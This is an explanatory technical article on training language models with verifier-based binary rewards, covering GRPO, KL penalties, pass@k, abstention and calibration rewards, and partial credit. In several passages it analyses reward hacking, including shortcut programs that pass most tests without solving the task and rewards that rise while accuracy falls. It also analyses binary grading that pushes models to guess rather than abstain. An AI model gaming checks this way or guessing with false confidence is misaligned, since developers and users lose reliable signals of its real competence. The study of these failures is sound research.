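# Verifier-based reward for language models: binary correctness checkers and the outputs they allow

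## How an automatic check becomes a training reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a program can check the result. The model writes an output, such as an answer to a maths problem, a piece of code or a proof. The program compares the answer with a key, runs the code against tests or checks the proof, and returns a reward of 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. Training raises the probability of outputs that pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes RLVR as the method behind most open reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer and have weights anyone can download.

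The checking program is called the verifier. Its verdict on an output y for a prompt x, written v(y,x), has only two possible values, so the reward is binary. This gives the model one bit of feedback on an output that may be tens of thousands of words long. Much of the research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is about what a model keeps and loses when trained on so little feedback.

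### Distributions over outputs

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. They are conditional probabilities because they depend on the prompt and the tokens already produced. The probability of a whole output y given the prompt x is written π₀(y|x), where the bar means "given", and it is the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens. For example, if the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.8 and the second has probability 0.5 given the first, the answer has probability 0.4.

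For each prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over all the texts it could write. The base model π₀ is the distribution before RLVR starts, and the policy π is the distribution that training changes. The two are identical at the first step. "Base" here means before RLVR, and the model has often already had other kinds of training.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π₀:

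KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], summed over all outputs y.

For example, a prompt might have only two possible outputs, "yes" and "no". If the base model π₀ gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy π gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.1 to "no", then KL(π‖π₀) = 0.9·ln 1.8 + 0.1·ln 0.2, about 0.37, while KL(π₀‖π) is about 0.51. Both would be 0 if the two distributions were identical. If the policy instead gives "no" a probability of 0, KL(π‖π₀) rises only to ln 2, about 0.69, but KL(π₀‖π) becomes infinite because the base model still gives "no" a probability of 0.5.

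### What does the checking

Verifiers differ mainly in what they compare an output with. The simplest are answer checkers, which test only the final answer and not the working that leads to it. They extract the answer, usually from a box or a pair of tags that the prompt asks for, and normalise it by stripping spaces, units and formatting. Then they test whether it is equivalent to the answer in the key, using string rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra, so that 1/2 and 0.5 can count as the same number. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) uses a standard library for this, Hugging Face's math-verify, and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

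Code needs another approach because many different programs can do the same job. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran programs against unit tests instead of comparing them with a reference text. A unit test is a short check that runs the code on an input and compares the result with the expected one. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. They ran the programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents faulty or malicious code from doing damage.

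The same idea extends to agents that work in a terminal over many steps, where the test inspects the state the agent leaves behind. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) describes training a production coding agent with a checker that is added to the sandbox only after the agent has exited, so the agent cannot read or tamper with it. Before training, the developers also ran all 14,601 task environments to remove broken ones. They classed 6.9% as invalid, most of them because the environment failed a check of its starting state.

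Proof checkers are the strictest kind of automatic check. In Lean, a proof assistant, both a mathematical statement and its proof are code, and a small core program accepts the proof only if it establishes the statement. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) applies this kind of check to software, using a formal-verification toolchain to provide the reward.

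Some tasks need neither an answer key nor a test suite, because a program can check an output against the task's rules. Filling in a Sudoku grid is hard, for example, but checking a full grid takes a few lines of code. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) use this difference in difficulty by pairing each question with a verifier instead of an answer. They had a language model write the verifiers, which gave them 418 distinct environments, and generated 16,000 training problems from these. One problem asks for the path with the lowest total through a grid of numbers. Its verifier computes that total by dynamic programming and compares it with the number in the output.

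The last kind of checker is a model judge, a language model that compares an output with a reference answer and returns a verdict. Model judges can handle phrasings that string rules miss. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open model, found that model-based verifiers for science and maths tasks beat plain math-verify by 2.0% on average over 450 training steps. Judges are slower and more expensive than rules. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) limits the cost by having a fast judge score every output and pass uncertain cases to a stronger one. A judge's verdict has the same form as a unit test's, but the neural network that produces it makes errors of its own.

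### How this differs from a learned reward

The older way to get a reward for a language model is to train a second network, called a reward model, to score its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs for the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train the reward model to give that output the higher score. The score can cover tone or helpfulness, which no program can test. But it is an estimate, and long training against it tends to produce outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking.

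*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese lab DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes using both rule-based and preference-based rewards. For maths, code and logic, the lab used only rules, because it had seen models exploit neural reward models during large-scale training and because retraining reward models takes compute. For general requests, it trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, with preferences from another model, DeepSeek-V3, instead of from people as in RLHF. It applied the preference reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because it had found that more steps could lead to reward hacking. *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, tested adding a reward model's score to the checker's verdict. The verdict alone worked better, and the combination was noisier.

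In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) sorts the stages of training after pretraining by the source of the training signal. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples, preference tuning uses a learned judge, and RLVR uses a program. The division is useful, though model judges blur the line between the last two.

### Filter and fine-tune

The simplest use of a verifier's verdicts is to filter training data. Developers sample outputs from the model, discard those that the verifier rejects, and fine-tune the model on the rest, which means training it further to predict exactly those texts.

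In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used an answer check in a training loop. They prompted GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with a few worked examples to write a rationale and an answer for each question in a training set. They kept the rationales that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the model on them, used the new model to generate the next batch, and repeated until performance stopped improving. They restarted each round of fine-tuning from the original model to limit overfitting.

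A problem that the model never solves adds nothing to the training set, so the loop stops making progress once the model solves no new problems. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the correct answer as a hint, asking for a rationale that leads to it, and then deleting the hint from the training example. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the full method reached 72.5% accuracy, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned model about 30 times larger.

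Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran a single large round instead, which they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They sampled 100 solutions to each training question in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They discarded solutions with a wrong answer or faulty arithmetic, then kept one for each distinct list of equations. Fine-tuning on these together with the original solutions raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%, and pooling solutions from several models raised it to 49.3%.

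The 7B model produced an average of 53.3 correct solutions per question, but only 5.25 distinct ones. A 33B model produced 88.7 correct solutions and 2.78 distinct ones, and the method did not improve it. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the number of distinct solutions drives the improvement. They also remove duplicates, which changes the proportions of the training data because a solution that appeared forty times then counts once.

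Filtering is closely related to reinforcement learning. Suppose we want to maximise the expected verdict, the average of v(y,x) over outputs drawn from π. Its gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, is the average of v(y,x)·∇log π(y|x). An output with v = 0 contributes nothing to the gradient, and an accepted one contributes the same term as in ordinary fine-tuning. Zelikman and colleagues point out that their loop approximates this gradient, except that it picks the most probable token at each step instead of sampling at random, and takes several training steps on the same batch.

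### Sample a group, score it, update

Reinforcement learning makes two changes. It samples from the policy as it currently stands, so the training data shift with every update, and it usually makes use of the rejected outputs too. The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt it goes as follows:

1. Sample a group of G outputs from the current policy.
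2. Run the verifier on each output to get its reward rᵢ, either 1 or 0.
3. Compute each output's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, with both statistics taken over the group.
4. Adjust the parameters to make outputs with a positive advantage more probable and outputs with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose G = 8 and the verifier accepts 2 outputs and rejects 6. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviation is 0.5625 for each accepted output and 0.0625 for each rejected one, so the variance is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each accepted output gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The positive advantages sum to +3.46 and the negative ones to −3.46, so they balance.

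The advantage for a given verdict depends on how many outputs in the group pass. If only 1 output of 8 passes, its advantage is +2.65. If 6 pass, each of them gets +0.58 and the two failures each get −1.73. Rare successes and rare failures therefore move the policy most, while a group in which all the rewards are equal doesn't move it because no reward deviates from the mean.

Every token in an output receives that output's advantage A, whether it belongs to a useful step or a detour. GRPO also keeps a single batch from moving the policy far. For each token, it computes the ratio ρ of the token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the policy that sampled the output, and it maximises the smaller of ρ·A and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A. With ε = 0.2, the objective stops pushing up the probability of a token in an accepted output once it has risen by 20%, and stops pushing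 down the probability of a token in a rejected output once it has fallen by 20%.

The clipping comes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO compares each reward with the prediction of a separate value model, which is typically about as large as the policy and has to train alongside it. This takes a lot of memory and compute. The prediction is also hard to make when the reward arrives only at the end, because half a program gives little indication of whether the finished one will pass. GRPO replaces the prediction with the group's average reward. This requires more sampling, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with far more outputs per prompt than earlier methods.

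### The penalty for leaving the base model

In its standard form RLVR maximises the verdict minus a charge for distance from the base model. Averaged over prompts, the objective is

J(π) = E[v(y,x)] − β·KL(π‖π₀), with y drawn from π.

The weight β sets how large the penalty is for moving away from π₀. Computing the KL term exactly would require summing over all possible texts, which is infeasible, so training estimates it from the sampled outputs. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* takes the ratio u = π₀/π and uses u − log u − 1, which is never negative and gives the correct KL value on average.

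Published values of β are not directly comparable. *Tulu 3* gives a reward of 10 for a correct output and used β = 0.05 for its final 8-billion-parameter model, which is equivalent to 0.005 on a reward scale of 0 to 1. GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation but not the penalty, so the penalty's strength relative to the reward varies from prompt to prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Over a run of 10,400 steps, this kind of penalty slows changes to the policy without tying it to the original base model.

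Many recent recipes set β to 0, which removes the penalty. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) cites several that optimise only the expected verdict. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, following DAPO, an influential variant of GRPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family, also omits it. Others keep it, including *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) and *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the second of which uses β = 0.1 with groups of 8. Without the penalty, π₀ does not appear in the objective, so the base model matters only as the starting point and the source of the first samples.

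### Counting successes over several tries

Accuracy on one try hides a good deal about a distribution, so the field also reports pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is accepted. If each sample passes with probability p, this equals 1 − (1−p)^k. In practice p is unknown. Chen and colleagues sample n outputs per problem, with n at least k, count the c that pass, and compute

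pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sized subsets that contain no accepted output. They then average the result over problems.

The group above, with 2 accepted outputs of 8, gives pass@4 = 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Plugging the observed rate of 0.25 into the simple formula gives only 0.68. The simple formula is biased because (1−p)^k curves upwards as a function of p, so random errors in the estimate of p inflate the estimated chance of failure on average. The subset count is unbiased because each subset is itself a fair draw of k samples.

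The choice of k can greatly change a model's pass@k score. Codex, the model that Chen and colleagues trained on public code, solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100. Kruszewski and colleagues read pass@1 as a measure of precision and pass@256 as a measure of coverage, the range of problems that a model can solve at all. A training method can raise one and lower the other. Scores also depend on temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

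### Origin and present use

The components came together over about a year. *DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024, but still used a learned reward model to score the 64 outputs it sampled per question. *Tulu 3* coined the name RLVR that November. It kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function, and trained with PPO on about 30,000 prompts from two maths datasets and a set of instructions with checkable constraints. The 8-billion-parameter model improved modestly, from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on the harder MATH benchmark, and its average over all tests rose by 0.4 points.

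*DeepSeek-R1* made the method widely known in January 2025. The lab trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, without supervised fine-tuning. It sampled 16 outputs per question and rewarded each output for a correct answer and for the correct format. Pass@1 on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while the outputs grew steadily longer. Comparing these results with those of *Tulu 3* does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the starting model, the length of the outputs and the scale of training all differed.

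By 2026 RLVR was a routine stage in building a model. *Olmo 3* places it third, after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, and extends it to domains beyond maths and code. *Step 3.5 Flash* pairs each RLVR prompt with its own verifier and uses a separate reward model for tasks that no verifier covers. Early work scored a single answer, whereas *PaperSearchQA* (2026) trains a model that searches scientific papers over several steps before it answers. Here y is the whole sequence of searches and reasoning, and a single verdict at the end still applies to all of it.

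## What a yes-or-no reward cannot tell apart

A binary reward splits the possible outputs for each prompt into an accepted set, where v(y,x) = 1, and a rejected set, where v(y,x) = 0. The choice of numbers matters little. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a variant of GRPO, used +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. GRPO turns these into the same advantages as 1 and 0, because normalising within the group cancels any shift or change of scale. Whatever the two numbers are, the reward does not distinguish between two accepted outputs or between two rejected ones.

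### Ties among accepted outputs

The expected reward of a policy on a prompt is

E[v(y,x)] = Σ π(y|x)·v(y,x), summed over all outputs y.

The expected reward is the total probability that π gives to the accepted set. If π puts all its probability there, then v = 1 wherever π(y|x) > 0, so the expected reward is Σ π(y|x) = 1. No policy can score higher, because v never exceeds 1.

The proof does not depend on how π spreads its probability within the accepted set. If a prompt asks for a function that sorts a list, thousands of different programs pass the tests. A policy that always writes the same one-line library call has an expected reward of 1, and so does a policy that varies between merge sort, quicksort and other accepted programs. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that there are infinitely many best policies whenever at least two outputs are acceptable,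 because any mixture of them is also best. If only one output had the highest reward, the only best policy would be to produce that output every time.

Moving probability from one accepted output to another never changes the expected reward, so two policies that each pass 70% of the time get the same expected reward, however different their correct answers are. GRPO doesn't distinguish between accepted outputs either. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) point out that all the accepted outputs in a group share one advantage. They also prove that every policy confined to the accepted set is a stationary point, meaning that the objective doesn't favor moving from one such policy to another.

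A yes-or-no reward gives every correct answer the same score, so it doesn't determine how often the model produces each one. This doesn't matter to someone who wants one sorted list, but it does to someone who samples a hundred programs hoping that one solves a hard problem. A KL penalty favours the base model's proportions among correct answers. Without a penalty, the randomness of training determines the proportions, usually by concentrating the policy on a few answers.

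### Ties among rejected outputs

A program that fails one test out of twenty because of an off-by-one error gets a reward of 0, and so does an empty file. If every output in a group gets the same reward, GRPO leaves the policy unchanged, even when some outputs are closer to correct than others.

If each output passes with probability p, all G outputs in a group fail with probability (1−p)^G and all pass with probability p^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore 1 − p^G − (1−p)^G, as *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) states in its analysis of group size. At a success rate of 1%, all the outputs in a group of 8 fail with probability 0.99⁸, or 92%. Larger groups help only slowly, and it takes 69 outputs for at least one success to be more likely than not.

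The formula is symmetric, so a prompt that the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. Verma describes a band of useful prompts that shrinks from both ends. As the model improves, it solves more prompts on every attempt, while it still fails the hardest ones every time. The reward curve then flattens, which a developer can easily mistake for convergence. Verma recommends logging the share of groups with no variance from the first training step, and splitting it into all-pass and all-fail groups, because all-pass groups are a reason to add harder prompts and all-fail groups a reason to add easier ones.

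Two of Verma's runs show how hard it is to tell from the reward alone whether a model is learning. In one, the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the base model could not do the task, so there were no successes to reinforce. In the other, which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths, 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Verma had decided to stop that run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the remaining steps.

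Yu and colleagues address this problem with dynamic sampling. They are concerned that uninformative groups still take up places in the batch, making its gradient smaller and noisier. They sample 16 outputs per prompt, discard every prompt whose outputs all pass or all fail, and draw new prompts until the batch is full. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026), which builds on the method, notes that this keeps the number of prompts in each batch constant.

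Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, adding their changes to plain GRPO one at a time. The earlier changes raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 30 to 42, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50, the largest single gain in the series. They added dynamic sampling last, so the eight-point gain might be different without the other changes.

Filling a batch with only mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect outputs, requires extra sampling. If every prompt had a success rate of 1%, only 7.7% of groups of 8 would be mixed, so filling one place in the batch would take 13 groups on average, or about 104 outputs. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions against this overhead, but Yu and colleagues report that it hardly changed their total training time. Their run needed fewer steps to reach the same score,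 and in a system where every output has to finish before the update, the few longest outputs largely determine generation time. That result depends on having enough prompts of medium difficulty.

Dynamic sampling also changes what the model trains on, since a prompt with a 1% success rate gets into the batch far less often than one with 50%. The groups it discards provide no training signal, so a prompt that the model never solves still contributes nothing, as in the filtering loop of *STaR*.

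### How much information a verdict carries

Information theory gives an upper limit on what any algorithm could learn from a verdict. For a success rate p, the entropy of the verdict in bits is

h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1−p)·log₂(1−p).

This is the average surprise of the verdict to an observer who knows p but hasn't seen the result. It is also the most that the observer can learn from the verdict, on average, about anything. At p = 0.5 it equals 1 bit. At p = 0.01, a pass carries log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits but comes only about once in a hundred tries, and a failure carries 0.0145 bits, so the average is about 0.08 bits.

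| Success rate p | Mixed groups, G = 8 | Mixed groups, G = 16 | Bits per verdict, h(p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 0.08 |
| 10% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 0.47 |
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 57.0% | 81.5% | 0.47 |
| 99% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 0.08 |

A group of 8 at a success rate of 1% therefore yields at most 0.65 bits. GRPO extracts less than that. For example, eight failures in a row are weak evidence that a prompt is hard, but GRPO doesn't use that evidence. Both measures in the table peak at a success rate of 50%, which is a good reason to train on prompts that the current model solves about half the time.

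### Guessing and "I don't know"

On questions of fact, a model can also decline to answer. An ordinary answer checker compares the output with the key, so "I don't know" gets 0, the same as a wrong answer. If the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering gets an average reward of p and abstaining gets 0, so answering gets more reward on average whenever p is above zero.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never among the best responses to a binary grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A date picked at random is right about once in 365 tries, so under binary grading it scores about 0.003 more on average than admitting ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*,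 a plain-language account of the same work, compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a wild guess might be right but a blank scores zero.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" focuses mainly on benchmarks. Of the ten popular benchmarks it examines, nine use binary grading and give no credit for abstaining, while WildBench gives partial credit. Developers choose models and methods by these scores, so the benchmarks encourage guessing indirectly. RLVR encourages it more directly, because the same kind of scoring determines the training reward.

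*TruthRL* (2025) confirms the effect in training, where abstention quickly fell to nearly zero with a binary reward. *KARL* (2026) also describes standard RLVR as making a model more confident and less likely to abstain. GRPO's arithmetic explains why. If a group contains only an abstention and a wrong answer, both get the same reward and nothing changes. If the group also contains a correct answer, the update penalizes the abstention exactly as much as the wrong answer.

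The remedy is to penalize wrong answers. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, then answering scores p − λ(1−p) on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This is above 0 only when p > λ/(1+λ). Setting λ = t/(1−t) makes that threshold equal to t, so answering scores more than abstaining only when confidence is above t. A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. With t = 0, the penalty disappears and the reward is binary again.

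*TruthRL* penalises a wrong answer by 1. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the rewards are then 0 and −1 and the advantages +1 and −1, so the update favours abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) instead rewards "I don't know" directly. On multiple-choice questions, a modest reward substantially reduced wrong answers with a limited loss of correct ones.

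Too much encouragement to abstain can keep a model from improving. Suppose a model currently solves a question 1% of the time. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, an attempt earns −0.98 on average and abstaining earns 0, so training teaches the model to abstain. It then stops sampling the attempts that might have succeeded, so it cannot learn from them. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, tries to prevent this by adjusting the reward for refusing to each question. The reward starts at one minus an estimate of the model's success rate on that question. Measured rates below 5% are counted as 5%, so that the model does not give up early on hard questions. A further penalty applies when the agent refuses too often across a batch.

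A fixed penalty also builds a single confidence threshold into the model, although the right threshold depends on the use. A medical question may call for 90% confidence and a pub quiz for none. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier method called Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold into the prompt so that one model can adapt to it. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* trains a model towards such targets and reports competitive calibration, with general abilities largely intact.

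*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 follow-up in *Nature*, tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple safeguard looks useful. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. On 4,326 factual questions, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 0.71 to 0.61, which makes it look harmful. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised the score on the same outputs from 0.43 to 0.52. For OpenAI's GPT-5, it lowered accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42 but raised the penalized score from 0.05 to 0.28.

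The researchers also stated the scoring rule in the prompt. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models they tested scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by never answering. Telling the models the penalty did not make them cautious enough, which suggests that prompting alone can't replace training.

### Rewarding an honest statement of confidence

A model can also give an answer together with its confidence in it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to output an answer and a number q between 0 and 1, and use the reward

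v − (q − v)².

The second term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. With full confidence, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1. At a confidence of q = 0.5, they earn 0.75 and −0.25.

If the answer is right with probability p, the average reward works out as

p − [p(1−q)² + (1−p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q = p, so the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting the true probability. That reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The verifier still returns only 1 or 0.

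The logarithmic score also favours honest probabilities, but it could not replace the Brier score here because its penalty has no limit. Under the logarithmic score, an answer with an even chance of being right earns at most 0.5 − ln 2 ≈ −0.19 on average. An answer that is certainly wrong earns 0 if the model gives it zero confidence, so the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. Damani and colleagues see the same danger in earlier methods that reward calibration alone.

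They tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The main task was a version of HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the examples and both from another third, so many questions were partly or wholly unanswerable from the text. They measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when answers are grouped into bins by stated confidence.

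| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Verdict plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Training with a binary reward also reduced the error on HotpotQA, from 0.53 to 0.37, and training on maths had a similar effect on maths problems. The damage to calibration commonly attributed to binary rewards appeared on the other datasets, where the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46 and accuracy hardly changed. The new reward still left an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks, which is large.

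Most of the gain comes from the reward. The model trained with the binary reward had an error of 0.37 on HotpotQA, and prompting it to reason about its uncertainty lowered that only to 0.34. The model trained with the new reward stayed at 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning.

The Brier term also makes rewards differ within some groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Two wrong answers with confidences of 0.1 and 0.9 earn −0.01 and −0.81, so the group produces a gradient. That gradient favours whatever distinguishes the less confident output, so it can teach a model to recognise that it is failing but does little to teach it how to answer correctly.

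### Partial credit

The usual remedy for groups in which every answer fails is a score between 0 and 1. A code checker can return the share of tests passed, and a Sudoku checker the share of rows, columns and boxes without a repeated digit. Rubrics can provide such scores for tasks without an exact checker. Eight failing programs can then get eight different scores, and GRPO can push the policy towards the better ones. A suite of ten tests has eleven possible scores, so a single score can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Verma recommends a graded reward as the first fix for unanimous groups, but warns that it gives a model more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right.

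Partial credit helps when a higher score means the output is closer to correct, but on many tasks nobody knows how to measure how close an output is. If the answer to a maths problem is 42, an output of 41 may come from sound working with one slip or from a guess, and an output of 7 may come from better working than either.

Rewarding the share of tests passed can favour a shortcut that never solves the task over an attempt that sometimes does. Only a fully correct program scores 1, so a policy that always solves the task is still the best one, but the model can't do that yet. Suppose nine of ten tests cover simple cases and the tenth requires the real algorithm. A shortcut that handles only the simple cases scores 0.9 every time. A genuine attempt that solves the task 30% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 0.3. A binary reward would give the shortcut 0 and leave the genuine attempt's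 average at 0.3. In general, if failed attempts score 0, a near miss that scores s has a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt with success rate p whenever s > p. This is the same calculation as for abstaining, with the near miss in place of "I don't know".

Suppose a GRPO group contains four shortcuts with a reward of 0.9, one correct program with a reward of 1 and three crashes with a reward of 0. The correct program gets an advantage of +0.95 and each shortcut gets +0.73, so the shortcuts' combined advantage is about three times the correct program's. With a binary reward, the correct program would get +2.65 and each of the other seven outputs −0.38.

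Making partial credit a small fraction of the full reward helps only when the group contains a correct output. Developers add partial credit for groups that contain none, and in those groups its size has no effect because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If one output takes a shortcut and the other seven crash, the shortcut gets an advantage of +2.65 whether its reward is 0.9 or 0.09.

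Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. For rewards with several components, the book's remedy is to gate them on correctness. A strict gate counts the other components only when the answer is right. This removes the incentive to collect partial credit for wrong answers, but groups without a correct answer remain as uninformative as before.

Graded reward terms are safer when they address something other than correctness. *DAPO* adds a length penalty that grows from 0 to −1 over the last 4,096 tokens before a limit of 20,480. This distinguishes long correct outputs from shorter ones, which a yes-or-no reward cannot do. The AIME score rose from 38 to 41 with the penalty.

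Easier prompts are another way to get mixed groups, and they keep the reward tied to correctness. Moving from prompts with a 1% success rate to prompts with a 10% success rate raises the share of groups of 8 that are mixed from 7.7% to 57%. This works only if such prompts exist and what the model learns from them carries over to the harder ones.

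## The filtered target: the base model restricted to accepted outputs

The verdict leaves open how often a model should give each correct answer. The filtered target, p*, settles this by taking its proportions from the base model. Start with the base model's distribution, remove every output that the verifier rejects, and rescale the rest so that the probabilities sum to one:

p*(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·v(y,x) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π₀(y|x)·v(y,x), summed over all outputs y.

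Z(x) is the acceptance rate, the probability that the verifier accepts an output sampled from the base model. Each prompt has its own Z and p*. If the base model never produces an accepted output for a prompt, Z is 0 and p* does not exist.

Dymetman gives the example of a prompt with five possible outputs, which have probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25 under the base model. The verifier accepts the first three, so Z = 0.10 + 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.5. Dividing by Z doubles the three accepted probabilities, so p* is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0). The second output is 2.2 times as likely as the first under both the base model and p*.

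p* is the base model conditioned on acceptance. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) illustrates why this is attractive. Suppose a model is 100 times as likely to write that people first cultivated potatoes in South America as that they did so in Africa, and both sentences satisfy the constraint. Under p* the ratio is still exactly 100, so filtering preserves the model's knowledge about the accepted outputs. It also preserves mistakes that the verifier doesn't check for. If the base model favoured Africa and the verifier did not check geography, p* would favour Africa by the same factor.

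### Why no fully accepted distribution is closer

Among all the distributions that produce only accepted outputs, p* has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The proof takes two lines. Let q be any distribution that gives probability only to accepted outputs. For those outputs the definition of p* gives π₀ = Z·p*, so

KL(q‖π₀) = Σ q·log[q / (Z·p*)] = KL(q‖p*) − log Z.

The term −log Z is the same for every q. The term KL(q‖p*) is never negative, and it is zero only when q = p*. So p* is the unique minimizer, and its divergence from the base model is −log Z.

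In the five-output example, the unavoidable divergence from the base model is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. A policy that always produces the first output is also fully accepted, but its divergence is −ln 0.10 = 2.30, which is the unavoidable 0.69 plus 1.61 for never producing the other two correct answers. The unavoidable part grows slowly as prompts get harder, from 2.30 at an acceptance rate of 10% to 4.61 at 1%.

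p* is the closest fully accepted distribution to π₀ when distance is measured by KL(q‖π₀), but not when the order is reversed. KL(π₀‖q) is infinite for every fully accepted q, so p* scores no better than a policy that has memorised one answer.

Being closest to the base model doesn't make p* good or varied. If nine in ten of the base model's accepted solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning, so do nine in ten of p*'s. If almost all of the base model's accepted solutions to a problem use the same method, so do almost all of p*'s.

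The KL divergence compares output probabilities, not network weights. Producing p* might therefore require a large change to the base model's weights, and it might be that no practical network can represent p*.

### How the KL penalty leads to p*

Maximising the RLVR objective, J(π) = E[v(y,x)] − β·KL(π‖π₀), turns out to be the same as moving π towards a particular distribution, called the tilted distribution:

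p_β(y|x) = π₀(y|x)·exp(v(y,x)/β) / Z_β(x), where Z_β = 1 − Z + Z·e^(1/β).

The target distribution for a given β is the base model's distribution with the probability of each accepted output multiplied by e^(1/β), and all probabilities then divided by their new total, Z_β. This division makes rejected outputs less likely but does not reduce their probability to zero.

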